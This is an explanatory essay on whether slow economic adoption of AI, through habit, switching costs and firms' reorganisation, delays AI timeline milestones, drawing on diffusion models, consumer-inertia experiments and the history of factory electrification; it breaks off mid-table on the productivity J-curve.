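# Slow economic adoption of AI and what it means for AI timelines

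## What the argument says and what it could delay

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a stated milestone, such as writing all of a company's software or doing any job that a person can do from a computer. Many of these forecasts have moved close to the present, some to 2027. A common reply is that AI will take decades to change the economy, whatever it can do in a laboratory, because people keep their habits and firms reorganise slowly. This reply relies on economic inertia, the tendency of people and firms to keep their present tools, suppliers and routines when a better option exists. Inertia produces an adoption lag, the time between a technology's arrival and its use by enough people to change output.

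ChatGPT offers a small example. In 2024 OpenAI added "thinking" models to it, which work through a problem at length before answering. Almost a year later, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose one on any given day, according to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025). Use of the thinking models rose steeply after OpenAI released GPT-5 with software that picks the model automatically. The count covers individuals rather than firms, and it doesn't separate people who never considered the other models from people who didn't need a slower answer. Only people who would have benefited from a thinking model but stayed with the old one show inertia.

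In a firm, the same choice involves more people. A reviewer at Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, gives an example in which a lab trains a new language model, a vendor builds a legal research tool on it, and someone then has to persuade law firms to adopt the tool. Even if the tool is good, the partners may have a contract with their present supplier, the junior lawyers may be used to the old search commands, and somebody has to check the new tool's citations before they reach a court. The money, time, risk and effort of changing tools make up the switching cost, which a firm can avoid this year by keeping the tool it has.

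### Five premises

The argument relies on five premises to conclude from cases like these that transformative AI, meaning AI with an economic effect comparable to the industrial revolution's, will arrive late.

1. People and firms change their tools slowly, even when a better one is on offer.
2. AI is no exception, although it reaches most offices as software and needs no new machinery there.
3. Inertia, rather than some ability that AI still lacks, explains why people use it as little as they do.
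4. The resulting lag either postpones the milestones that forecasters predict or slows down what comes after them.
5. Forecasters left the lag out, and therefore expected the milestones too soon.

Slow adoption can come from a technology's limits or from its users' inertia, and each explanation needs its own evidence. The history of steam power shows how easy it is to mistake the first for the second. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712, but engines didn't drive ships and trains until about a century later. This was mainly because Newcomen's engine was heavy, burned a lot of coal, and moved back and forth, which suited a pump but not a mill. Engineers spent decades fixing these faults. Someone who counted only the engines in use could have wrongly blamed mill owners for the slow adoption.

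The premise about what the lag delays allows two possibilities, with very different consequences for timelines. If slow adoption only lengthens the period after a milestone, a forecaster who predicted the milestone's date made no mistake by ignoring slow adoption. The criticism that forecasters were too early then fails, even if firms are as slow as the argument requires.

### Who expects a slow transition

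Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, wrote the best-known statement of the slow view, the essay "AI as Normal Technology", in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a technology like electricity and the internet, and they expect its effects to be profound but spread over decades. They write that impacts "will be slow and gradual even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". When disappointment with GPT-5 led readers to adopt their view, Narayanan and Kapoor found it strange, because they don't count one weak release or one breakthrough as evidence either way.

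Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, expects large gains in the end but modest ones for some years, mainly because the sectors slowest to change hold back the rest. Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, guessed in 2024 that the transition would take decades, as steam and electric power did. But he also thinks it is reasonable to expect sustained growth of more than 10% a year eventually.

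*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, calls people with this outlook "economic skeptics" and distinguishes them from researchers who doubt that present methods can reach human-level AI at all. An economic skeptic can believe that human-level AI will exist before 2030 and still expect the economic transformation in the 2040s or later.

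Narayanan and Kapoor adapt their framework from older work on diffusion, the spread of a technology through a population of users or firms. They distinguish invention, innovation and diffusion, and divide diffusion into early adoption by individuals and adaptation by organisations and institutions. In slides for a talk, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gave each stage an example, a kind of evidence and some limits on its speed. The uplift studies in his scheme measure how much AI speeds up a given kind of work, so an uplift of 2x means the work is done twice as fast.

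| Stage | Example | Evidence | Limits on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention: methods and abilities | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers herding onto the same ideas |
| Innovation: products | An AI code editor | Uplift studies | The last mile of development; the gap between capable and reliable |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves; safety |
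| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

A company with a popular chatbot can make a new ability available to hundreds of millions of people overnight. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish this deployment from diffusion, which depends on how many people use the ability, for how long and for what. They grant that instant deployment removes one old source of delay. In the 1990s, a household might wait years for computers to become cheap enough before it could decide whether to go online. They think removing this delay has probably made diffusion "slightly faster", and that it feels much faster because everyone now has to decide about each new use as soon as they hear of it.

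The later stages can also affect the earlier ones. As Steve Newman explains in *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor think developers can make much of their progress only by watching how products perform in real use, as the makers of self-driving cars had to. If that is right, slow adoption could also slow invention and so delay the milestones themselves. Without some feedback of this kind, slow adoption would delay only the later stages.

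### Four dates

For any one ability, it helps to keep four dates apart:

- the date a laboratory has a system with the ability;
- the date a product with the ability goes on sale;
- the date most of the firms that could use it do use it;
- the date output has changed because of it.

Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages: a capability exists, companies build it into widely used products and workflows, and society begins to change measurably. They use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. They point out that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. For the question of inertia, it is useful to split the middle stage into product release and widespread use, because buyers' habits have little influence on when a vendor releases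 a product but a great deal on when most firms use it.

In his newsletter post *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives a longer list of what people may mean by a timeline. It includes the time until some system has particular capabilities, until AI affects the physical world, until AI has taken over AI research, and until human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Of these, only the effect on the physical world plainly depends on people outside the AI companies adopting new tools, and even there one company with a few robots could have some effect.

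The laboratory date has already passed for many abilities. As of December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and write most of the code at the leading AI companies. The evaluation group METR estimates that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guesses that AI accounts for around 80% of the acceleration (reported in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).

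In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor judged that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help. They did not think it would lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie largely outside the technology. But they acknowledged in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens. The doubled pace estimated above, with people still in charge of the research, does not meet that condition but is a step toward it.

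### What the definitions settle in advance

Whether inertia can delay a milestone depends first on how the forecaster defines that milestone. Holden Karnofsky introduced the term transformative AI in 2016 for AI that causes a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, put a number on the idea for her 2020 forecast. World economic growth rose from roughly 0.1% a year before the industrial revolution to roughly 1% after it, a tenfold acceleration. Growth is now 2 to 3% a year, so another tenfold acceleration would bring it to 20 to 30%, enough to double the world economy in less than four years.

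Cotra forecast when AI systems capable of causing such growth would exist, not the year in which growth would reach that rate. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2022), she explained that she had in mind systems that would cause such growth if their makers sold them in a free market and people used them wherever they were profitable. The makers might instead use them for something else, such as seeking a military advantage, and the growth might then not appear. Because her definition assumes no adoption lag, evidence that firms are slow to adopt AI cannot show that her median, 2050 in the original report, was too early. It can only show that the growth will come some time after the systems do.

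The condition leaves open whether switching costs count when deciding where AI is profitable. A strict reader could count them, because a firm that would spend more on retraining its staff than it would ever save is not passing up a profit. If switching costs were large, AI would then have to be more capable to count as transformative, since it would have to save firms more than they spent on adopting it. Firms that put off profitable adoption merely out of habit would still not change the date.

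Newer milestones depend even less on the wider economy. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, builds its predictions around the Automated Coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines this as an AI good enough that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The milestone therefore depends on only one company, whose staff build AI for a living. Their habits could still slow adoption, but probably much less than those of an insurer or a town hall.

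The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) contains more exact versions. Its authors imagine placing the future AI in a company of the present day:

- An Automated Coder, running on 5% of the company's computing power, would let it work as fast with no human coders as it would with human coders and no AI.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher must also match a research staff in which everyone is as skilled as the best person there, on 1% of the computing power. The skill in question is "research taste", which covers choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Put informally, a company would choose this AI over a team of the best human researchers working without AI.
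- A Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI could fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare.
- An artificial superintelligence could do the same jobs far better. Its lead over the best humans would be twice the lead of the best humans over the median professional.

Even the milestone that mentions 95% of remote jobs is about what an AI could do, with at most three months allowed for fitting it into the work. It doesn't require any employer to have replaced anyone. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Hospitals will very likely still be running their old software in 2027, but that wouldn't contradict the forecast.

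The argument from inertia is right that the AI Futures Project left the wider economy out of its 2025 model. But Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, thinks that including general economic automation would make the takeoff (the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it) somewhat faster, not slower as the argument implies.

Definitions can also create an apparent adoption lag that respondents may not have expected. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, and the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. The 69-year gap probably reflects how respondents interpreted two differently worded questions more than any view about inertia, and Sarma and colleagues cite it in one place as a framing effect. Elsewhere they say that the later milestone requires economic deployment as well as capability,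 which would make the gap partly a forecast of slow adoption. That reading is doubtful because, in the AI Futures Project's wording, the survey asked when all human occupations would become "fully automatable", and an occupation can be automatable long before any employer automates it. Machines that outperform people at every task should be able to fill every occupation.

### Delays that are not inertia

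Slow use has other causes, and much of the slow view rests on them. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation all stop doctors from handing their decisions to a chatbot. A doctor who would gladly delegate a diagnosis but is not allowed to could start within weeks if the rules changed. The two also mention air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology despite its obvious drawbacks. Replacing it requires coordinating many parties and reforming an institution, and better software would not remove that difficulty.

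Sarma and colleagues also list physical limits among the reasons for slow diffusion, namely robotics, manufacturing and infrastructure, which all take time to build. A shortage of robots would delay adoption even if businesses were eager to use AI.

Unlike the other causes of delay, a deliberate slowdown can directly affect when an ability first exists. Mowshowitz thinks laboratories acting together, or governments, might limit how fast AI advances or halt frontier development, and says that timelines would then lengthen. The 2027 forecast would then be wrong about the year, but not because it was wrong about the technology or because of consumers' habits.

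Narayanan and Kapoor treat most of these obstacles together as limits on speed, which is reasonable because they want to know how long the whole process takes. They describe their view as a prescription as well as a prediction. Newman reads it as resting on the prediction that no fast path leads to AI general enough to break the pattern of earlier technologies, and on people choosing to keep supervising AI and accept the delay that caution brings. Their case could therefore hold even if inertia turned out to be weak, but the narrower argument in the five premises would fail, because it relies on delay that is not caused by laws, missing robots or decisions to go slowly.

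### The length of an adoption lag

Economists often describe diffusion with a logistic curve, which is S-shaped. Let a(t) be the share of eventual users who have taken up a technology by time t, in years:

a(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−k(t − t0)))

Here t0 is the date at which half of them have adopted, and k sets the speed. The curve assumes that people adopt after contact with those who already have, so the yearly increase depends on both how many people have adopted and how many have not yet done so. This gives da/dt = k·a·(1 − a). Early on, the number of users multiplies by about exp(k) each year. Adoption grows fastest at the halfway point, at a rate of k/4 a year.

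To find how long the main part of the spread takes, solve for t:

t = t0 + (1/k) · ln(a/(1 − a))

At 90% adoption a/(1 − a) is 9, and at 10% it is 1/9. The time from 10% to 90% is therefore (ln 9 − ln(1/9))/k = 2 ln 9/k, or about 4.4/k years. This is ten years if k = 0.44 and four years if k = 1.1. In the early phase, the number of users grows by about 55% a year for the slower technology and triples each year for the faster one.

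Suppose a laboratory develops some ability in 2027 and a tenth of firms use it by 2030. Nine tenths will use it by 2040 at the slower speed and by 2034 at the faster one. Inertia can lower k or push back t0, and either change delays the date when most firms use the ability. The laboratory date stays at 2027 because it does not appear in the formula.

The formula also does not account for how much adopters use the technology. A firm whose staff consult a chatbot once a month counts as an adopter, and so does a firm that has rebuilt its business around AI. Output may therefore change well after the adoption curve has flattened.

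## Habit, brand loyalty and the cost of switching

Suppose a new search engine is better than the one on someone's laptop, but the person goes on using the old one. There are four common reasons for this:

- Habit: after years of use, the old engine feels easier or more pleasant than it would to a newcomer.
- Switching costs: the person would rather have the new engine but doesn't want to spend time finding the right settings.
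- Inattention: the person never stops to compare the two.
- Trust in a known name: the person assumes that the unfamiliar engine is worse, without having tried it.

The person may also have tried both and preferred the old one, which would not be inertia. Sales figures are the same in all these cases, so researchers look for situations where the causes lead to different choices. When an employer cancels everyone's insurance plan and makes them pick a new one, nobody can keep the old plan through inattention. When an experimenter guides people through their browser's settings, switching takes almost no effort. Paying people to try an unfamiliar product for two weeks can reveal whether they had misjudged it. Habit is harder to isolate because it builds up over years, but researchers can study people who move to another part of the country and take their habits with them.

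### Groceries, insurance and electricity

The leading brand of coffee or mayonnaise often differs from one American region to another. In a 2012 paper on the evolution of brand preferences, the economists Bart Bronnenberg, Jean-Pierre Dubé and Matthew Gentzkow used these differences to measure habit. They combined the grocery purchases of about 38,000 households with a survey of where the shoppers had lived previously. People who move find the same shelves, prices and advertisements as their new neighbours, so any remaining difference in what they buy should come from their past. About 60% of the gap between the old and new regions' brand choices closed as soon as a person moved. The remaining 40% took more than 20 years to halve.

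Most of a shopper's choices therefore follow what the local shops stock and advertise, but the old habits behind the rest can last half a lifetime. Someone who buys the second-best mayonnaise for 20 years loses very little, though, so the result doesn't show that people would keep a habit that made them much worse off.

Health insurance is a better test of that, because mistakes are expensive. *Nudging people with better information may actually hurt health insurance markets* (2014) describes Handel's study of about 8,000 employees at a large American firm over six years. Midway through, the employer replaced most of its plans and required everyone to choose again, which showed what people wanted when they had no default plan. In later years each person's chosen plan was the default, and prices changed substantially.

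The clearest evidence comes from new staff. In the second year after the change, comprehensive cover became $2,000 more expensive relative to the other plans. People who joined the firm that year had to choose a plan at the new prices. They were far less likely to have comprehensive cover than people who had joined a year earlier, many of whom already had it and kept it. The two groups had about 1,500 members each and were almost identical demographically.

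Handel estimates that inertia cost the average employee $2,032 a year. He separates inertia from a lasting preference for one insurance plan, but his estimate combines inattention with the effort of switching. Most people think about insurance no more than once a year, whereas someone who uses a chatbot every day has many more chances to notice its faults and hear about a rival.

Every electricity retailer in Texas delivers the same power over the same wires, so the market comes close to a pure test of trust in a known brand. In *Power to Choose*, Hortaçsu, Madanizadeh and Puller found that households rarely looked for another retailer and that those who did still favoured the established company's brand. According to Hortaçsu, most households stayed with that company although a new one would have cut their bills by around 8%.

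### An experiment with Google and Bing

Search engines are closer to AI products, since people use them daily and can change them for free. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, ran a field experiment to find out why so few people use Microsoft's Bing. In spring 2024 they recruited American desktop users, who installed a browser extension that recorded their searches. The final sample had 1,461 people, and 96% of them mainly used Google. The researchers assigned the Google users at random to several groups, including these:

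- An active-choice group had to pick a default search engine, with step-by-step help to set it. Only 1.2% picked Bing.
- A paid-trial group could earn money by using Bing for two weeks, and then made the same guided choice. For $10, 58% switched, and 33% of those who switched decided to keep Bing.
- A changed-default group could earn $10 by using Bing for two days, after which nobody reminded them to change back. Among those who did it, Bing's share of searches was still 46% two months later.

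The active-choice result suggests that few people stay with Google because of the effort of switching or inattention, since removing both changed almost nothing. Many more people chose Bing after the paid trial, and the main difference was that they had used it. When the researchers asked people in this group why they had stayed with Bing, 66% said it was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it. In the changed-default group, 38% of those still on Bing said they preferred it, but 42% had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort.

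In another part of the experiment, the extension reversed the order of Bing's results for some participants, putting the least relevant links on each page at the top. Two weeks with ordinary Bing raised ratings of the links by almost as much as this reversal lowered them. Google users had apparently expected Bing's results to be almost as bad as the reversed ones.

Allcott and colleagues put the causes into one equation. Let s be the share of users who have left their default search engine:

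s = (1 − φ) · S(q − σ(1 − δ))

φ is the share of people who never pay attention, and q is how much better the other engine seems to everyone else (negative if it seems worse). σ is the one-off switching cost, and δ is the weight a user gives to the next two weeks compared with the present two, so σ(1 − δ) spreads the cost over all the time that follows. S(x) is the share of users whose personal leaning towards the default is worth less than x. Inattention raises φ, effort raises σ, and mistrust of an unfamiliar name lowers q.

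They estimated from the experiment that σ is close to zero and φ is 34%. They also calculated that Bing's share would rise from 11% to 24% if inattention, switching costs and mistaken beliefs all disappeared. Google would still have about three quarters of the market because most people prefer it. Attributing Google's whole lead to inertia would be badly wrong, and it is easy to make the same mistake about any product with loyal customers.

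The participants were paid survey-takers, who were more educated than the average American. They probably didn't take part on employer-managed computers, so the experiment may understate how hard it is to leave a default that an employer has set. Switching may also be harder on phones.

### How long a loyal user waits

Suppose a rival AI tool is worth $20 a month more to someone than their current tool. Switching would take time and effort worth $100 to them, and their current supplier will match the rival in three months. Switching today would gain them $60 (3 × $20) but cost them $100, so they do better to stay and get the improvement three months late.

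More generally, let b be the monthly benefit of the better tool, T the number of months until the present supplier catches up, and C the switching cost. Switching pays if bT > C. With the figures above, the rival's lead must last more than five months. If the rival's tool were worth $100 a month more, a three-month lead would be enough, because the gain would be $300. Switching costs therefore hold people back mainly when an improvement is small or short-lived, and then they lose little by waiting.

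The delay doesn't grow with time either. If the current supplier always releases each improvement three months after the rival, its customers will still be three months behind in ten years. A customer who expected the rival to stay ahead permanently would see more than three months of benefit in switching, and would probably switch.

The "thinking" models described earlier show how short the wait can be. OpenAI released a preview of its first one in September 2024, and Google released an experimental version in December. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed in January 2025 and Anthropic in February. Someone who would use only Anthropic's Claude waited about five months.

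Now suppose the current supplier will never use AI. It has no catch-up date, so T is as long as the customer would keep using the tool. Over three years the better tool is worth 36 × $20 = $720, so a switching cost of $100 can't explain why anyone would stay. People might still stay through inattention, or because they wrongly expect the AI tool to be bad.

They might also be attached to the old service. A customer pays a switching cost once, but loses something every month by leaving a service they like. If a client values dealing with a human accountant at $25 a month, they will never switch to an AI service that is otherwise $20 a month better, however long it keeps that advantage. If the advantage grows to $50 a month, the client's net gain from switching is $25 a month, which covers the $100 switching cost in four months.

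The first premise of the argument from inertia depends on what people are loyal to. Users who prefer one AI company over another are delayed by roughly the time that company needs to catch up, while those who stay with a service without AI, or with a human professional, can be delayed for years. Evidence of brand loyalty therefore supports a slow transition only if the loyalty keeps people from using AI.

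### Loyalty to one AI company

Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) compiles estimates from the web-traffic firm Similarweb for the seven largest chatbot websites. The three largest had these shares of visits worldwide:

| Chatbot | February 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 76.5% | 73.1% | 54.7% | 56.6% |
| Gemini (Google) | 5.6% | 14.0% | 27.4% | 24.7% |
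| Claude (Anthropic) | 1.4% | 2.3% | 8.2% | 11.7% |

ChatGPT's market share fell by 20 percentage points in 20 months, mainly because the market grew. ChatGPT had 6.05 billion visits in October 2026, only 2% fewer than a year earlier, while visits to Gemini and Claude together grew by about 2.5 billion. The fall in share therefore doesn't necessarily mean that users left. Existing users may have stayed while newcomers went elsewhere, or they may have kept ChatGPT and opened a second account with a rival. Visit counts can't distinguish between these possibilities.

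Other measures give very different shares. The app-data firm Apptopia estimated that ChatGPT's share of the chatbot app market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% in early 2026, Fortune (2026) reported. Graphite counted website and app sessions together and gave ChatGPT more than 81% across six chatbots in September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). The gap may be partly because counting sessions gives more weight to people who open an app many times a day. With estimates this far apart, any single market share is weak evidence for or against loyalty.

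Retention is a more direct measure because it follows the same people over time. Rijo (2026), in *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds*, reported that six-month retention among new users of Claude's website rose from 25% to 45%. Even after that increase, more than half of new users were no longer using the site six months later. Trying a chatbot clearly doesn't commit a person to it, though some of those who left may have given up on chatbots altogether.

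Inertia also contributed to Gemini's rise. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) attributes that rise to Google's existing search engine, Android phones and office software. People who wouldn't have looked for a new chatbot found one in a product they already used.

Web traffic is a weaker measure of use by firms, which often reach a model through their own software. Claude had only 3.3% of chatbot web traffic in February 2026 but was much stronger among business customers, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT still leads the chatbot market but its dominance is slipping* (2026). In mid-2025, the investment firm Menlo Ventures, which owns part of Anthropic, surveyed companies and developers that build on language models. Only 11% had changed supplier in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from their existing supplier and 23% had changed nothing.

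If the survey is representative, business customers are very loyal, but their loyalty doesn't make most of them fall behind. Two thirds got a newer model without leaving their supplier. Only the 23% who changed nothing could have been using an outdated model out of inertia, and some of them may have had a model that already met their needs.

Users can also become attached to a particular model. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users found the older model warmer and protested, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT has so many users that this could still be hundreds of thousands of people, but that is far too few to slow the spread of newer models.

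The episode also shows how an AI company can end its customers' inertia. Because it runs the model on its own computers, it can withdraw the old version and move everyone to the new one, much as Handel's employer cancelled the old insurance plans. A company that sold software on discs in the 1990s could not take the old version away from customers who were happy with it.

### Loyalty to services without AI

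Some older services have lost customers quickly. Chegg, which sells homework help to students, lost 61% of its web visits in a year, while visits to chatbots grew 91%. Rijo (2026) reported these figures in *Chegg loses 61% of web visits as chatbots gain 90.82% YoY*, drawing on a study of 9,531 online tools through April 2026. The study-card site Quizlet lost 29%, and translation sites lost 22.5% overall. Students had little reason to be loyal, since a chatbot answered the same questions immediately and often for free. Chegg has also blamed Google for answering students' questions on its own results page, so some students may have left Chegg without choosing a chatbot.

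#### Search

In May 2024, Google began putting AI summaries, called AI Overviews, above its ordinary search results in the United States. People who used only Google therefore waited about 18 months after ChatGPT's release for AI answers. They might have waited much longer if Google had kept its search engine as it was in 2022. Allcott and colleagues found that almost none of Google's users would leave when asked to choose a search engine, so an unchanged Google might have kept most of them away from AI answers for years.

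These summaries now appear in more than 43% of American searches, according to Similarweb. AI Mode, a more conversational version that users must select, grew fast at first but has since levelled off. Similarweb infers that people accept AI inside a familiar tool much more readily than they adopt a new tool built around AI. But the summaries appear automatically, so their growth partly reflects Google's decisions about when to show them.

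In September 2026, search engines still sent the 1,000 most popular websites 28 times as many visits as chatbots did, according to Similarweb estimates collected by locaihost_data (2026) in *Which of the top 1,000 websites get the most visits*. The ratio exaggerates the difference in use, because a person who gets a full answer from a chatbot doesn't need to click on a link, but it does suggest that the habit of searching is still strong. That habit no longer keeps people away from AI, because Google has built AI into the search page.

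#### Coding tools

Programmers can switch AI suppliers more easily than almost anyone. Popular AI code editors, such as Cursor, offer models from several companies in one menu, so trying a rival takes seconds. Cursor is also based on Visual Studio Code, which many programmers already used, and those who switch can keep their shortcuts and extensions. For a choice between models, C in the inequality above is close to zero, so even a lead of a few weeks can justify switching.

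The habit of coding without AI is harder to keep. Programmers who like writing every line by hand work beside colleagues who use AI, and most can see when a colleague finishes sooner. Adoption is slower at employers that forbid outside AI tools on security grounds or approve only one. Those delays come from how firms make decisions and have little to do with individual habit.

#### Medicine

People are more reluctant to replace a human with a machine when their health is at stake. Brookings' *Putting on the brakes* cites surveys from before modern chatbots in which three in five Americans said they would be uncomfortable with a robot caregiver for themselves or a family member. Such answers may not predict behaviour well. In the same period, more than 70% of drivers told the motoring organisation AAA that they would be too afraid to ride in an autonomous vehicle, and people in Phoenix attacked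 Waymo's test cars. Waymo has since built a paid driverless taxi service in several cities. But a service can grow for years by serving only the willing minority, so Waymo's success doesn't prove that the others have changed their minds.

In a 2019 experiment, Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge offered students a free assessment of their stress levels. 40% signed up when a doctor would make the diagnosis, compared with 26% when a computer would, although the researchers described both as equally accurate. The students had little at stake and no doctor of their own to leave, so the difference reflects a preference for humans more than a switching cost. Older patients with a serious illness and a doctor they have known for years might be much more reluctant to rely on a computer.

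The researchers traced the reluctance to a belief that a machine would overlook what was particular about each patient. The reluctance disappeared when the computer only supported a doctor's decision, so a patient who insists on seeing a doctor may still accept a diagnosis that AI helped make. In surveys by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors using some form of AI in their work rose from 38% in 2023 to 66% in 2024, though much of this use was for paperwork.

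Patients' loyalty to human doctors could add many years to the delay that licensing and liability law cause for a clinic that replaces doctors altogether. The 2019 experiment doesn't show how long this preference would last once people had tried such a clinic. Google users rated Bing higher after using it for two weeks, and patients might similarly revise their opinion of an AI doctor. But they would have to try it first, and nobody can set an AI doctor as a patient's default as easily as the researchers set Bing.

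## Why firms take years to reorganise around a new technology

A person can start using a new chatbot the same day, but a firm may have to change its records, procedures and several people's jobs before it earns anything from buying one. Economists call these changes complementary investments because the tool and the changes are worth more together than apart.

Suppose a lawyer spends five hours drafting a contract and a partner spends five hours reviewing it. An AI tool that drafts five times as fast cuts the total from ten hours to six, because the review takes as long as before. To save more, the firm has to change how it reviews contracts, perhaps by having the partner check only the unusual clauses. If it charges by the hour, it also has to change its prices, or the tool will reduce its income.

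Some tools, such as a washing machine that replaces scrubbing by hand, need almost no changes of this kind. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, contrast such tools with the barcode scanners that shops began to install in the 1970s. A scanner saved some labour at the till, but a shop got the full benefit only once it had stock-control software, trained staff, and suppliers who printed barcodes on their packaging.

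Some uses of AI fit into a firm's existing systems, while others require the firm to reorganise. A bank can add an AI fraud detector to its payment system with little trouble. Deploying AI across a whole company is harder. *AI Deployment and Productivity* (Nomura and Tatsumi, 2026) says it involves connecting the AI to old computer systems, meeting security and data rules, and deciding who approves its work and who handles the cases it can't. The paper gives no data on how long this takes. When the consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026, nearly nine in ten said their organisations regularly used AI. But outside a small group of high performers, only about a quarter had redesigned their workflows around it. The rest had mostly added AI to their existing workflows, much as factory owners did with their first electric motors.

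### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

In a 1990 paper, "The Dynamo and the Computer", the economic historian Paul David used electrification to explain why computers had done so little for productivity. In 1900, about 20 years after Thomas Edison's light bulb, only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power for factory machinery. David argued that firms were slow to switch because replacing factories that still worked was unprofitable (quoted in Pethokoukis, 2023, *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*).

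The technical history comes largely from Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*. Factories went through four arrangements:

1. A single steam engine or water wheel turned a long steel shaft under the ceiling, and belts carried the power down to machines standing in rows below. The shaft turned all day even if only one machine was in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.
2. From the 1880s, some owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shaft and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms.
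3. From the 1890s, owners began to give each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. They could then switch off an idle department, or build a wing at an angle to the main building.
4. After the First World War, a separate motor on each machine became the usual arrangement, and the shafts disappeared.

Switching from steam to electric power saved factories very little money by itself. Group motors typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of a product, so the saving was less than 1% of the total. The large gains came from rearranging the factory. Once every machine had its own motor, owners could place machines in the order the work passed through them. Cranes could move through the space where the shafts had been, and the floor was better lit.

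At a technical meeting in 1901, an engineering professor summarised manufacturers' reports that powering factories with electric motors often raised output by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers. Enthusiasts probably supplied many of these reports, but the reported gains help explain why later buyers cared so little about saving coal.

Electric motors provided 25% of the power for factory machinery in 1909, 53% in 1919 and about 78% in 1929. Productivity accelerated only towards the end of this period. According to *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999), total factor productivity (output relative to inputs of both capital and labour) in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. The growth rate rose in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

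Electricity only partly explains the rise in factory productivity in the 1920s. The First World War and then new laws cut off mass immigration from Europe, and factory workers' real hourly wages were 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. David and Wright think expensive labour and electric factories reinforced each other.

#### Why owners kept the old factories

An owner could rationally keep a steam-driven factory for years. Suppose it costs $10 to run for each unit of goods, and a new electric factory would cost $8 to run plus $3 for the building and equipment. The owner has already paid for the old factory, so they compare $10 with $11 and keep it. Someone without a factory has to pay for one either way. If a new steam factory also costs $3 per unit to build, they compare $13 with $11 and choose electricity. Devine found this pattern among the power companies' customers, who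 were more willing to buy electricity for a new factory than to scrap equipment they already had.

Other parts of the system were late too. Toolmakers still designed most machines for belts in 1901, and a 1928 textbook described built-in motors as only a trend. Cheap electricity from power companies arrived mainly after 1914. David added that the country needed architects and engineers who had worked out the details in many kinds of factory, experience they could gain only by building such factories.

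Factory owners' delay in switching from steam to electricity was mostly not inertia, because an electric factory was often not yet better for someone who already had a working steam one. Adopting AI requires less scrapping, since an insurer, for example, has no steam engine to write off, although it may have old software that is expensive to replace. But a firm eventually has to decide what to do about machinery that wears out, while it can keep an approval procedure for as long as nobody questions it.

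### The productivity J-curve

Economists faced the same puzzle with AI in the 2010s. Syverson's slides, *The Productivity J-Curve* (2022), contrast AI's rapid progress in recognising images and predicting protein structures with official figures showing that productivity growth slowed after 2004 in 27 of 32 rich countries. The paper behind the slides, also called *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018), attributes part of the puzzle to how statisticians count investment.

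When a firm buys a computer, the statistics record an investment. When its staff spend a year working out how to use the computer well, the statistics record their wages but usually not the new way of working that they create. Economists call such assets intangible capital. A firm with 100 workers shows the effect:

| Year | Workers making goods | Workers reorganising | Measured output | Measured output per worker |
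|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | $10.0m | $100,000 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | $9.0m | $90,000 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | $9.0m | $90,000 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | $11.5m | $115,000 |

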